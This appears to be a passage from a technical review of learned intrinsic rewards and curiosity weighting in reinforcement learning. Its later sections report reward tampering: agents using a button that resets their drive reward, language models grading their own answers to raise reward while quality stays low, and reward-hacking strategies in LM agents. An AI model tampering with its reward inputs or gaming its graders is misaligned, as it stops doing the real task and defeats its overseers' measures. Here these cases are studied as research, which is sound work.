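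In a harder version, the agent first had to fetch a key, and agents trained on the task reward alone never learned to open a box. Agents with the learned reward explored almost as well as a strategy designed by hand. In another version, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward began to penalize the agent for its current choice, which made its actions more random and helped it adapt.

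When Zheng and colleagues removed the reward function's memory, performance fell sharply. Scoring single episodes instead of lifetimes also lowered performance in all three object tasks, because it penalized any episode the agent spent gathering information.

These results suggest that a reward function shaped by earlier agents that found the goal can partly make up for the missing signal when a new agent has never found it. The earlier lifetimes must include some successes, and the new task must resemble the old ones. All the experiments used small grids.

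### Rewards that work for other learners

A reward function specifies what the agent should achieve but not how to do it. To test whether this helps with transfer, the researchers reversed the movement actions, so that "left" moved the agent right and "up" moved it down. In another test, they added four diagonal moves. The learned reward still trained new agents successfully, because it depended on where the agent went and not on which action took it there. It also worked for agents that used Q-learning, a different algorithm from the one used to train the reward.

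RL² transfers a policy instead of a reward. The policy has a memory and adapts to each new task as it goes. With the original actions, it beat the learned reward, since it could already move around the grid and didn't have to start from random behavior. It did poorly with reversed actions, and it could not be used at all with the extra moves or with Q-learning. A learned reward is therefore more attractive when the next learner will have different actions or a different learning algorithm.

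### Avoiding the derivative through learning

Two other methods avoid differentiating through the policy's updates. Zhang, Stadie and Ba (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem*, feed parameters of the reward network into the policy network. They add random noise to these parameters during training, so the policy learns how to behave under a range of similar reward functions. The outer loop can then use the connection between the two networks to estimate how the policy's task return would change if the reward parameters changed.

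This assumes that the connection captures how training would change the policy. In practice only the policy's last layer depended on the reward parameters, so the answer was approximate. Zhang and colleagues' final policies still beat both LIRPG and plain PPO on the simulated robots they tested, although the method was behind on several robots during the first half of training. They also kept the intrinsic and task rewards on a similar scale by penalizing differences between their totals over each stretch of experience.

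Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, treat the reward function as a reinforcement learning agent. Its actions are the rewards it gives the learner, and it is scored by how well the learner does at the task. Both are trained with PPO. Training the reward function requires no information about how the learner learns, but the researchers expect this to make its gradient estimates noisier.

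They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point, close a door or press a button. The positions varied, and each new learner had only 4,000 steps, or eight episodes. Learners trained with the learned reward succeeded more often than those trained with a detailed reward written by hand. Learners rewarded only for success made little or no progress.

After training, the reward function used only the signal that an attempt had succeeded. During training, the outer loop scored it with the detailed hand-written reward. This got around the missing signal by putting a proxy at the top of the hierarchy, where a flaw could affect every reward below it. Pappalardo and colleagues measured the success rate separately, and it showed no sign of such harm in these tests. They list training on success alone as a next step. In a broader test with ten kinds of task for training and five new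 kinds for evaluation, success rates were considerably lower on the new kinds.

### Learning the update rule

A reward affects an agent only through the rule that updates the policy from experience, and researchers have begun to learn that rule as well. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) uses a neural network to define the agent's entire training objective and trains that network by meta-gradient within one lifetime. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) learns a rule across many environments, including what the agent predicts and how it uses the predictions. Trained only on toy problems, the rule also worked to some extent on Atari games.

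*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) scaled up this approach with a population of agents in many complex environments. The discovered rule outperformed every existing rule on the Atari benchmark. davidlxu (2026), in *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, reports that it also worked on benchmarks that were not used to discover it, including the dungeon game NetHack. A version trained on more varied environments performed even better.

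Some of the rule's predictions are about large rewards that will arrive soon, and others are about how random the agent's future actions will be. These predictions could partly serve as a proxy reward, because they give an early indication of a later outcome. But no one chose them or assigned them weights. They are also harder to inspect than the 13 event weights of a Capture the Flag agent, since Oh and colleagues had to analyse the trained rule to find out what it was predicting.

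In *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, Google DeepMind searches for learning algorithms for games with hidden information. It uses AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system in which language models write and revise code. AlphaEvolve's outer loop works by selection, so it doesn't need to differentiate through the learning process. The algorithms it found beat the best existing ones and include a new form of regret minimization, a family of methods that shift play towards moves that would have done better in earlier rounds. Because these algorithms are program code, they are easier to read than a neural network.

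## Learning only the weight on curiosity

LIRPG learned a whole reward function, but Zheng and colleagues still chose its mixing weight by hand. A smaller outer loop instead keeps an existing curiosity bonus and learns only its weight, λ. One number is easier to learn than a network, and a designer can inspect it at any point in training.

### Why a constant weight fails

In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), Chen, Hong and colleagues trained PPO agents on 61 Atari games with and without the RND bonus, using the single bonus weight that worked best across games. The agent with the bonus had a 49% chance of outscoring the agent without it (95% confidence interval 46 to 52%). The bonus helped a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge but hurt performance in James Bond.

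The researchers also tried several weights on a few of the games, and no single weight helped in all of them. Making the weighted bonus about as large as the game score improved results in James Bond but worsened them in Yars' Revenge. It is hard to guess whether a game needs a larger or smaller weight. James Bond is considered easy to explore, yet a large weight worked better there than a small one.

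The best weight also changes as the agent learns. An agent that has found no task reward loses nothing by exploring, but once it has found some, exploring takes time away from collecting it. Steadily lowering the weight during training worked better than keeping it constant.

Even small, similar tasks can need different weights. MiniGrid is a family of grid worlds in which an agent can turn, step forward, pick up or put down an object, and open a door. It sees at most a 7 × 7 patch of cells, and it receives a reward only when it completes the task. The tasks include:

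- **Empty:** walk to a goal square.
- **Unlock:** pick up a key and open a locked door.
- **DoorKey:** fetch the key, open the door and walk to a goal in the next room.
- **UnlockPickUp:** fetch the key, open the door and pick up an object in the next room.
- **FourRooms:** find a randomly placed goal in four connected rooms.
- **RedBlueDoors:** open a red door and then a blue one.

Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, tuned the weights of three bonuses by hand on five maps.

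| Map | Visit count | Entropy | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, 16 × 16 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| DoorKey, 16 × 16 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| FourRooms | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.05 |
| RedBlueDoors, 8 × 8 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

The chosen weight for ICM varies by a factor of 100,000. The weight for visit counts falls from 1 to 0.01 when the DoorKey grid gets larger, although the task is the same. These values don't show how much a wrong weight hurts performance, because many weights may work about equally well on an easy map.

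### A network that sets the weight at every step

*Meta-learning Adaptive Intrinsic Reward Weighting for Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ziki, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, measured the effect of a badly chosen weight on two tasks. The bonus was BYOL-Explore, which, like ICM, rewards errors in predicting learned features. The best constant weight was 0.001 on Unlock and 0.01 on the 16 × 16 Empty grid. On Unlock, agents with a weight of 0.01, ten times the best, did significantly worse than both agents with 0.001 and agents with no bonus. On Empty, agents with a weight of 0.001, a tenth of the best, did not do significantly worse than agents with 0.01.

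Ziki then replaced the constant with a small recurrent network, the reward combiner. At each step it receives the task reward and the bonus, both rescaled to a standard size, along with the agent's action, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. Its memory lets it account for what happened earlier in training. The agent learns with PPO from the task reward plus the weighted bonus.

The outer loop uses evolution strategies, which estimate a direction of improvement by trying random changes:

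1. Make two copies of the combiner, adding random noise to the parameters of one and subtracting the same noise from the other.
2. Pick Unlock or Empty at random, and train a new agent on it with each copy for 5 million steps.
3. Add up the task reward that each agent collected over its whole training. The copy with the higher total wins.
4. After many such pairs, move the combiner's parameters in the directions that won.

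Because each copy competes only with its partner on the same task, tasks with larger rewards do not dominate the result. The score covers an agent's entire training, so the method avoids the short-horizon bias of meta-gradients. It still needs some agents to earn task reward, because a pair in which neither does is a tie and has no effect on the combiner.

Ziki tested the trained combiner, without further changes, on DoorKey grids of four sizes and on UnlockPickUp, with 30 agents per condition. The reward for completing a task was

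1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed)

The table gives the average return at the end of training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Test task | Combiner | Combiner without action input |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, all four sizes | 0.533 (0.460–0.605) | 0.012 (0.010–0.014) |
| UnlockPickUp | 0.284 (0.193–0.389) | 0.000 |

On every DoorKey grid, agents with the combiner did significantly better than plain PPO, RND and BYOL-Explore, even though Ziki had tuned the constant weights of RND and BYOL-Explore separately for each grid size. On UnlockPickUp, agents with the combiner earned roughly 100 times as much reward as the comparison agents, although the combiner's training had included no task that rewarded picking up an object.

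Surprisingly, however, neither of the comparison agents, RND and BYOL-Explore, significantly improved on plain PPO in the test tasks, even with tuned weights. Ziki suspects that 5 million steps were too few for them. The results therefore show that the learned weight helped in a short training run, but constant weights might catch up in a longer one. The combiner's agents also had room to improve, since an agent that always finished UnlockPickUp in 25 of the 264 allowed steps would average about 0.91.

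### What the weight does near a door

The failure without action input suggests that the combiner uses actions to infer what the task involves. Ziki examined the weights the combiner gave one agent on the 5 × 5 DoorKey grid. In one episode, the weight reached 0.98 at the door, the highest value on the grid. Averaged over episodes, the weight at the door rose from about 0 to 0.08 during training, while the weight on ordinary floor stayed below about 0.03.

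The combiner does not receive the agent's position. Ziki hypothesizes that it instead recognizes the sequence of opening a door and then stepping forward. A high weight at the door makes sense, because opening it reveals a new room. The bonus shrank as the agent learned, so the weighted bonus at the door fell once the agent was close to its best performance. But in some episodes the weight was near zero everywhere, and the pattern was not consistent on larger grids or on UnlockPickUp. The observation comes from one agent on the smallest grid and may not explain the combiner's success elsewhere.

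### What the combiner costs

Training the combiner with a population of 128 over 80 generations took at least 10,240 full training runs, or about 51 billion steps. Ziki's search for a constant weight used 10 runs for each of 16 values, or 160 runs per task. Training the combiner therefore takes at least as many runs as 64 such searches, so it saves computation only if a designer reuses the combiner on more than 64 tasks. The combiner also performed better than the tuned constants on the test tasks, which could justify some of the computation.

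It is unknown how far the combiner can be reused. All the tasks came from one family of worlds and involved walking, keys and doors. The combiner needs the same set of actions in every task, so it could not be reused on a robot with different joints. Ziki chose the training tasks because they seemed relevant to the tests.

A fixed formula is easier to transfer. Ziki describes an earlier project by Ferran Alet and colleagues, which searched 2,500 ways of combining the rewards and selected the best on a simulated Moon landing. With task reward U, bonus I, current step t and total training length T, the winner was

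R = [(1 + I − t/T) × I + U × t/T] / (1 + I)

At the start of training R equals I, so the agent learns from curiosity alone. At the end, if the bonus has become small, R is close to U. The formula works with any set of actions, but it reduces the task reward early in training even when the agent has already found the goal.

### Agent57 chooses from a menu of weights

DeepMind's Atari agents of 2020 avoided both a long outer loop and a fixed schedule. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) trained one network to represent a family of policies, each with its own weight on a curiosity bonus. The bonus combined novelty within an episode, which resets each episode, with novelty over the agent's lifetime. Because the bonus never faded to zero, any policy trained on it would keep seeking novelty to some degree. The family therefore included a policy with a weight of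 zero, which learned from the other policies' experience but was trained to maximize only the game score.

Each weight came with its own discount factor. The policy with no curiosity had γ = 0.997, a horizon of about 333 steps, and the policy with the largest curiosity weight had γ = 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps. A short horizon is enough to learn from novelty bonuses, because they arrive at most steps and vary little in size, whereas game rewards may come much later. The pairing also reduces the risk of displacement, since the policy with the lowest 1 − γ threshold receives no bonus.

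*Never Give Up* picked a policy at random for each episode. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, replaced this with a bandit, an algorithm that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. It had 32 pairs of weight and discount factor, with γ now as high as 0.9999. Before each episode, it computed for every pair

average game score in recent episodes + c/√(number of recent tries)

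and chose the pair with the highest total, where c is a constant. The bandit's own reward was the undiscounted game score for the episode, with no curiosity bonus. It used only the last 160 episodes because a pair's value changes as the agent learns.

Until the agent scores, every average is equal, so the bandit spreads its episodes evenly over the pairs, which is a sensible default. A weakness is that a curious episode gets no credit for finding a new room if the points come in later episodes. Choosing a random pair in half of the training episodes partly makes up for this.

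Agent57 was the first such agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games, compared with 51 for *Never Give Up*. Part of the improvement came from using a bandit to choose the discount factor, which raised the number of games from 52 to 54 for an agent with no curiosity bonus. In Skiing, where the reward comes only at the end, the bandit soon settled on a long horizon. In James Bond and several other games, it tended to choose curious policies with short horizons at first, and less curious ones with longer horizons later.

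Training policies with different curiosity weights together can harm the policy with zero weight, which seeks only game score. In a test room, collecting a coin gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, so a policy with a large curiosity weight did best by avoiding the coin and exploring everywhere else. In *Never Give Up*, the zero-weight policy also had trouble collecting the coin when the researchers raised the largest weight, because one network had to predict values of very different sizes. Agent57 largely fixed this by using separate networks to predict game score and curiosity bonus.

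The bandit can adapt within a single training run, but Agent57's run was very long. It took 5 billion frames to pass the human benchmark on 51 games and 78 billion to pass it on Skiing. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) kept the basic idea, with one central bandit choosing among 16 pairs, and found that the bandit's own settings mattered little.

### Curiosity under a constraint

Chen and colleagues made the weight depend on whether curiosity is currently reducing the task reward. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), looks for the policy with the highest mixed return among those that earn as much task reward as possible. The highest possible task reward is unknown in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses that policy as the standard.

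The curious policy learns from

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

so the weight on curiosity, relative to the task, is 1/(1 + α). EIPO adjusts α by comparing the two policies' task returns:

new α = α − step size × (curious policy's return − task policy's return)

Suppose α is 1, the step size is 0.5, and the curious policy earns 4 while the task policy earns 6. Then α rises to 2, and curiosity's relative weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the curious policy earned more than the task policy, curiosity's relative weight would rise instead.

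The researchers tested this in a small world with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where objects moved to new places in every episode. An agent trained with RND alone kept returning to the corridor and did worse than an agent with no bonus. EIPO did better than both. Its weight on curiosity rose for about the first 500,000 steps, levelled off as the agent found the goal, and fell after about a million.

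On the 61 Atari games, EIPO had a 65% chance of outscoring the agent with no bonus, compared with 49% for ordinary RND. It also had a 59% chance of beating a version of RND whose weight fell on a fixed schedule. In most games EIPO lowered the weight on curiosity over time, but in Carnival it raised the weight late in training, which the fixed schedule would not have done, and the score jumped.

On games where RND beats plain PPO, EIPO showed no clear gain or loss compared with RND using the same reward scaling. The agent most needs to explore in these games, and a constraint could prevent it from doing so. EIPO's average score relative to PPO was 436, with a confidence interval from 109 to 875, and RND's was 427. A different method, which simply kept the curious policy close to the task policy, scored 1.5 and lost almost all the benefit of exploring.

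EIPO has to train two policies, and it spends some of its experience following the one that does not seek novelty. The designer also still has to choose some settings, including the starting value of α. The same starting value worked across all the games with RND, but the gains were less consistent with ICM. If neither policy has found any reward, their returns are equal and EIPO has no basis for changing α, so the starting value can matter most in the hardest games.

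### Bonuses that cancel out

A designer can also correct the bonus so that its weight does not affect which policy is best. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and Villalobos-Arias, 2024) showed how to do this for any bonus.

Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), a later version, can add a bonus and subtract it D steps later. To cancel a bonus b exactly, the later deduction must be b/γᴰ, or about 1.11b for D = 10 and γ = 0.99. Any remaining deductions must be made when the episode ends. In one grid world, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* found that a delay of 10 steps gave the most consistent results, better than a delay of one step or making all the deductions at the end.

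Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tested how GRM affects exploration, with ten runs for each bonus and map. On the 8 × 8 DoorKey grid, agents with GRM explored less early in training than agents with the plain bonus and took longer to reach the maximum reward. On Empty, they explored less than agents with no bonus, but this did little harm because the task needs hardly any exploration.

The results on harder maps were mixed. On the 16 × 16 DoorKey grid, no agent learned the task without a bonus, 4 of 10 learned it with visit counts, and 6 of 10 with visit counts and GRM. On RedBlueDoors, 8 of 10 learned without a bonus, all 10 with visit counts, and 7 with visit counts and GRM. With so few runs, chance could explain much of the difference between the results with and without GRM. In FourRooms, where the bonuses alone seemed to distract agents from the goal, GRM improved results with the entropy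 bonus but worsened them with visit counts.

The researchers also measured how much the time trained agents spent on each square diverged from that of the agent with no bonus. A divergence of 0 means that the two agents visited the same squares equally often, and 2 means that they had no squares in common. GRM reduced the divergence in only 5 of 12 comparisons. With the entropy bonus on RedBlueDoors, the divergence fell from 0.99 to 0.55, but with visit counts on Empty it rose from 0.42 to 0.79. This is consistent with GRM's guarantee about the best policy, because many of these agents had not reached that policy. The agent with no bonus had not always reached it either, and some of the policies that differed from that agent's were better.

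The weight still needed tuning with GRM. The best weight the researchers found for visit counts in FourRooms was 1 without GRM and 0.05 with it.

These corrections work less well in long episodes. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a less restrictive method that kept the benefit of the bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. According to Bahrpeyma, the method is practical because it doesn't require the correction to be independent of the agent's actions.

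## Searched drives and a button that resets them

The outer loops described so far tested rewards in environments where an agent could earn them only by acting on the world. An agent that can also change the inputs to its reward function might collect reward without doing the task. Chase Metoyer, a researcher at Northeastern University, tested this in two studies in November 2026. One used a reward Metoyer designed by hand, and the other used one that a search had chosen. Metoyer preregistered both studies, writing down the main predictions and statistical tests before seeing the results.

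### A reward for relieving needs

The reward is modeled on hunger. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an animal's drive as how far its body's state, such as its temperature and blood sugar, is from a set point. An outcome's reward is how much it reduces the drive. A meal is therefore worth more to a hungry animal. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that food becomes a punishment once the animal has eaten past its set point.

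Some writers on AI safety hope that rewards of this kind will be hard to abuse. According to *Preventing Goodheart with homeostatic rewards* (2022), the feedback keeps an animal from pursuing food to the point of harming itself, because each success lowers the value of the next. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* similarly argues that objectives an agent can fully satisfy are likely to be much safer than objectives it must maximize.

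Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave an agent three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. A new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up an object removes the need to grasp, and changing the state of a door removes the need to open. The drive D is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and the reward at each step is the fall in the drive:

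rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

D starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Removing one need at that point gives a reward of 0.25. As the needs grow back, the agent receives small negative rewards, and relieving the needs again only makes up for those losses.

As with signed progress on a hidden test set, the intermediate terms cancel over an episode of T steps, which leaves D₀ − D_T. With a discount factor γ, the total is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_{T−1}) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T

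The drive is never negative, so the terms after D₀ can only reduce the total. No policy can earn more than 0.75 from this reward in an episode, however long the episode lasts.

The formula differs slightly from potential-based shaping. With −D as the potential, the shaping reward would be Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁. Metoyer's reward is lower by (1 − γ)Dₜ₊₁, a small penalty for leaving needs unrelieved. The shaping theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the best policy still does the task, so Metoyer had to check this separately.

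### Adding the button

The main test used the 8 × 8 DoorKey task from MiniGrid and added the needs reward to the task reward with a weight of 1. One of the agent's seven actions, "done", normally does nothing. Metoyer changed it to set all three needs to zero, and under the reward formula, the agent then received a reward for the fall in its drive.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this tampering with the reward function's input. The agent leaves the formula intact but changes the information that goes into it. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at the destination and stops driving.

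Pressing the button at the first step earns the full 0.75, and pressing it again immediately gives no reward. The cap still holds because zero is a value a need can normally take. An agent that keeps pressing the button and never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75 in an episode, while an agent that reaches the goal also earns the task reward, which is close to 1 for a fast solution.

Metoyer found the shortest solution to each of 200 layouts, with a median length of 17 steps, and calculated the discounted return for pressing the button once or twice along the way. This return was at least 1.46 on every layout. The best policy therefore uses the button and still solves the task.

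The PPO agents mostly failed to find such a policy. Only 2 of 80 training runs solved DoorKey with the button available, compared with 71 of 80 with the same random seeds and no button. In KeyCorridorS3R1, another MiniGrid task with a key and a locked door, 0 of 20 runs succeeded with the button and 20 of 20 without it.

With slowly growing needs, these agents pressed the button on 6 to 10% of steps, less often than the 14% expected from random action. Their policies were nearly random in general. They picked up the key in 73 to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17%, and episodes usually ran close to the time limit. Even so, the agents collected 93 to 96% of the maximum needs reward.

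### A failure of the learner

When an agent exploits a reward, the exploit may be the best policy under that reward, or the agent may have failed to learn a better one. A designer needs to know which, because a stronger learner makes the first problem worse and may solve the second.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, analyse a clear failure of the objective, in which an agent tampers with its own reward (wireheading). Suppose tampering gives a reward of 1 at every step and honest work gives at most r < 1. With a discount factor γ < 1, an agent that always tampers gets a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − γ). If it works honestly for one step and then returns to tampering, it gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is less by 1 − r. Tampering is therefore the better choice at every step, for every discount factor below 1.

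They also trained language models to grade their own answers and used the grade as the reward. On a summarization task, the reward for Llama-3.1-8B rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. A better learner would only have reached the top grade sooner. When an outside measure set the reward instead, quality reached about 0.20.

In Metoyer's task, a better learner would have reached the goal. Everitt and colleagues ask what an agent has an incentive to do. The cap on the needs reward removes the incentive to abandon the task, but it doesn't ensure that a particular algorithm will learn the task. The television in Burda and colleagues' maze also gave agents a source of reward they controlled, but without a comparable cap.

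In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) report a related failure in text versions of small grid worlds. They trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which settled on strategies that earned reward early and never discovered the safer ones. Encouraging more random actions did not fix this. In one world, the exploit also earned more of the training reward, so the objective also contributed to the failure there. Metoyer's agents had almost the opposite problem, because they never settled on anything.

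It is still unclear why PPO failed. Metoyer suggests that a nearly random agent with a button already collects most of the needs reward, so it has little left to learn from that signal except when to press. Relief also arrives constantly, while the goal is rare, and PPO's rescaling of each batch of experience may let the frequent signal outweigh the occasional success. The training logs are consistent with this account but are not a test of it. All but one of the 80 runs reached the goal at least once. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn the task before getting worse. So in most runs, the needs reward prevented the agent from starting to learn the task.

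Metoyer also used the same small bonus for random behaviour in every run, although it could matter a lot for policies that ended up nearly random.

When there was no button and needs grew quickly, some agents found another bad strategy, which was to repeatedly drop the key and pick it up again. This happened in none of 20 DoorKey runs when a need took 160 steps to grow from 0 to 1, but in 18 of 20 when it took 30. At a still faster growth rate, agents that did this had a poor average discounted return of −0.94, because their other two needs stayed high. In KeyCorridorS3R1, the behavior appeared early in training and then faded.

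### Worse than no signal, until pressing costs something

The needs reward helps when the agent can't reset it, but with a reset button the agent does worse than with the task reward alone. At the slower growth rate, all 20 runs solved DoorKey with the needs reward and no button, 11 of 20 with the task reward alone, and 1 of 20 with the needs reward and the button. This comparison holds only when PPO rescales its batches, since agents with the task reward alone never learned DoorKey without rescaling.

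Metoyer then charged the agent for each press. Curve area in the table is the average success rate over the whole of training.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Curve area | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 0.042 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 0.147 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 0.601 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.816 | 0% |
| No button | 20 of 20 | 0.901 | – |

On a simplified grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. Metoyer expected PPO to keep pressing at a penalty of 0.1 and predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would solve the task, but all 20 did. The results did not support 9 of the study's 23 hypotheses, including this one.

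A rough calculation may help explain the jump between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 per press. An agent acting at random presses the button on one step in seven. Over a full episode at γ = 0.99, it loses about 0.14 in discounted reward at a penalty of 0.01 and 1.4 at 0.1. The larger loss is nearly twice the most it can get from the needs reward, so that reward can no longer make up for random pressing.

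The penalty for pressing the button is one more weight in the mixed reward, and here a wide range of values would work. But Metoyer could set it only because the button was known and each press was easy to detect.

### Searching for the needs

The hand-designed reward had never gone through an outer-loop search. One might expect such a search, as described in the optimal reward framework, to reject rewards that distract the agent. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether a reward chosen this way would help on a new task, and whether it would still help when a button that resets the drives was available.

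Each candidate reward had four needs, tied to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and changing the state of a door or opening a box. Each need had three settings:

- a weight between −1 and 1
- the amount of relief from one event
- the rate at which the need grows back, which could be zero

That makes twelve numbers. The reward was again the fall in the drive, now a weighted sum of squares.

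Metoyer compared CMA-ES with random search. CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the candidates that scored best. Each method tried 120 candidates. Six new agents trained with each candidate, three on DoorKey and three on UnlockPickUp, and the candidate's score was their average curve area on the task itself.

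The three best candidates from each method were then used to train ten more agents per task, and the best of the three became that method's final choice. The whole search took 1,560 training runs of about 2 million steps each and cost about $22 in cloud computing.

Each entry in the table is the average curve area over 20 new runs in the final evaluation. The search did not use KeyCorridorS3R2. That environment has several closed doors, and the agent must find a key in a side room to unlock the door to its target.

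| Reward added to the task reward | KeyCorridorS3R2 (unseen) | DoorKey | UnlockPickUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by CMA-ES | 0.457 | 0.837 | 0.349 |
| Chosen by random search | 0.298 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| None | 0.004 | 0.286 | 0.003 |
| Novelty within the episode | 0.064 | 0.603 | 0.006 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.768 | 0.903 | 0.073 |

On the unseen task, the reward chosen by CMA-ES clearly beat the task reward alone, the novelty bonus and the reward chosen by random search. But only 4 of its 20 runs met the study's standard for solving the task, compared with all 20 runs that used the hand-designed needs.

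The hand-designed reward had an advantage on KeyCorridorS3R2 because Metoyer had used knowledge of the task to choose which events it counted. It counted only picking up a key and opening the door that was locked at the start. On UnlockPickUp, where it counted any pickup and the opening of any door, it did much worse than the searched reward. Task knowledge probably helped more than the search did on KeyCorridorS3R2, but the two rewards also differed in whether the need to open doors increased again after being reduced.

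The reward chosen by CMA-ES consists mostly of one-time bonuses for the first pickup, the first drop and the first door or box in each episode. Only the need for new views grows back. This agrees with the earlier study, in which needs that grew back did not make agents learn DoorKey any faster than needs that stayed satisfied. The one-time bonuses may also explain the weaker result on the unseen task, because the agent uses up its reward for opening doors on the first door it tries, which may not be the locked one. Metoyer did not test this explanation.

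### Search scores that shrank

Metoyer had predicted that the CMA-ES reward would beat the random-search reward on both training tasks. Instead, the random-search reward had the higher average on DoorKey, and the difference on UnlockPickUp was small enough to be chance. Since each method supplied only one final reward, we can't tell from these results which method is better in general.

Random search may have done well because few settings mattered much. Good candidates tended to have positive weights on picking things up and opening things, and neither need grew back. About one random draw in 16 has all four of these features, so 120 draws should include seven or eight.

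*Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared four evolutionary algorithms that set how the weights on three drives change during training. CMA-ES did best on KeyCorridorS3R1, while the other three generalized less reliably than training on the task reward alone.

The scores from Metoyer's search were also a poor guide to which candidates were best.

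| Search method | Scores of the top three during the search | Scores of the same three on new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707, 0.692, 0.676 | 0.587, 0.596, 0.497 |
| Random search | 0.610, 0.584, 0.510 | 0.632, 0.626, 0.619 |

During the search, every CMA-ES finalist scored above every random-search finalist. With new seeds the order was completely reversed.

Some shrinkage is normal when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores. If 120 candidates were equally good, the luckiest would appear about 2.6 standard deviations better than average, and each score here was based on only six training runs. This kind of luck doesn't explain why all three random-search finalists improved, though the new seeds may have suited them better. A designer who relied on the search scores alone would have overestimated the CMA-ES rewards by 0.10 to 0.18.

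### The button returns

Metoyer then trained new agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES reward, with and without the reset button. The average curve area fell from 0.829 without the button to 0.136 with it, and solved runs fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. The 0.136 was also below the 0.286 for the task reward alone, although those runs used different seeds.

The searched reward has its own cap of 0.64 per episode, and agents with the button collected 0.637 on average. On the layouts that Metoyer had checked earlier, an agent that pressed once and then took the shortest path would earn almost all of that, plus at least 0.7 from the task. So this too looks like a failure to learn rather than a reward that favours giving up. The study also corrected flaws in how the earlier code detected events, such as its failure to register door openings in the first training episodes, so those flaws probably didn't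 cause the collapse.

The outer loop scored every candidate on the task, which was the right objective. But no agent in the search had a working button, so a reward that was easy to reset scored as well as one that was not. Metoyer concludes that selection can remove only the failures that occur in the environments used for selection, and recommends including any exploits a designer can anticipate, along with tasks that differ more in structure.

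The evidence for this comes from small grids, a single learning algorithm and a button that never carried a penalty for pressing it. The claim that the searched reward transfers rests on one unseen task. The argument about selection depends less on these details, because a search yields no information about an option that none of its agents had.

It is less certain that adding the button to the search would have produced a safe reward. The twelve settings could allow one. For example, if the four weights add up to zero or less, the agent gains nothing by pressing the button at the start of an episode. Metoyer did not run that search, and it would cover only the shortcuts someone had thought to include.

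## Training language models on several rewards at once

Language-model training also mixes rewards from several layers. A model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the answer can earn:

- an outcome reward, when a program confirms that the final result is right, for example that code passes its tests
- process rewards, which score the intermediate steps
- format and length rewards, for laying out the answer properly or keeping it short
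- a judge's score, from a model trained on people's preferences or a language model that applies a rubric (a list of criteria)
- a confidence reward, which depends on how sure the model is of its own answer

Developers usually choose the weights by hand and sometimes make one reward conditional on another. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) trains a model to do part of its reasoning in internal states instead of text. The model receives +1 or −1 depending on whether its final answer is correct, and another +1 or −1 depending on whether it correctly marks where the hidden reasoning starts and stops. It can also earn a bonus for using hidden reasoning, but only if the answer is correct.

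### How GRPO changes the weights

Many of these systems train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. PPO trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them with each other:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of four answers is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the correct answer's advantage is +1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.58.

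Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, work out what this formula does to a weighted sum of rewards. Within each group,

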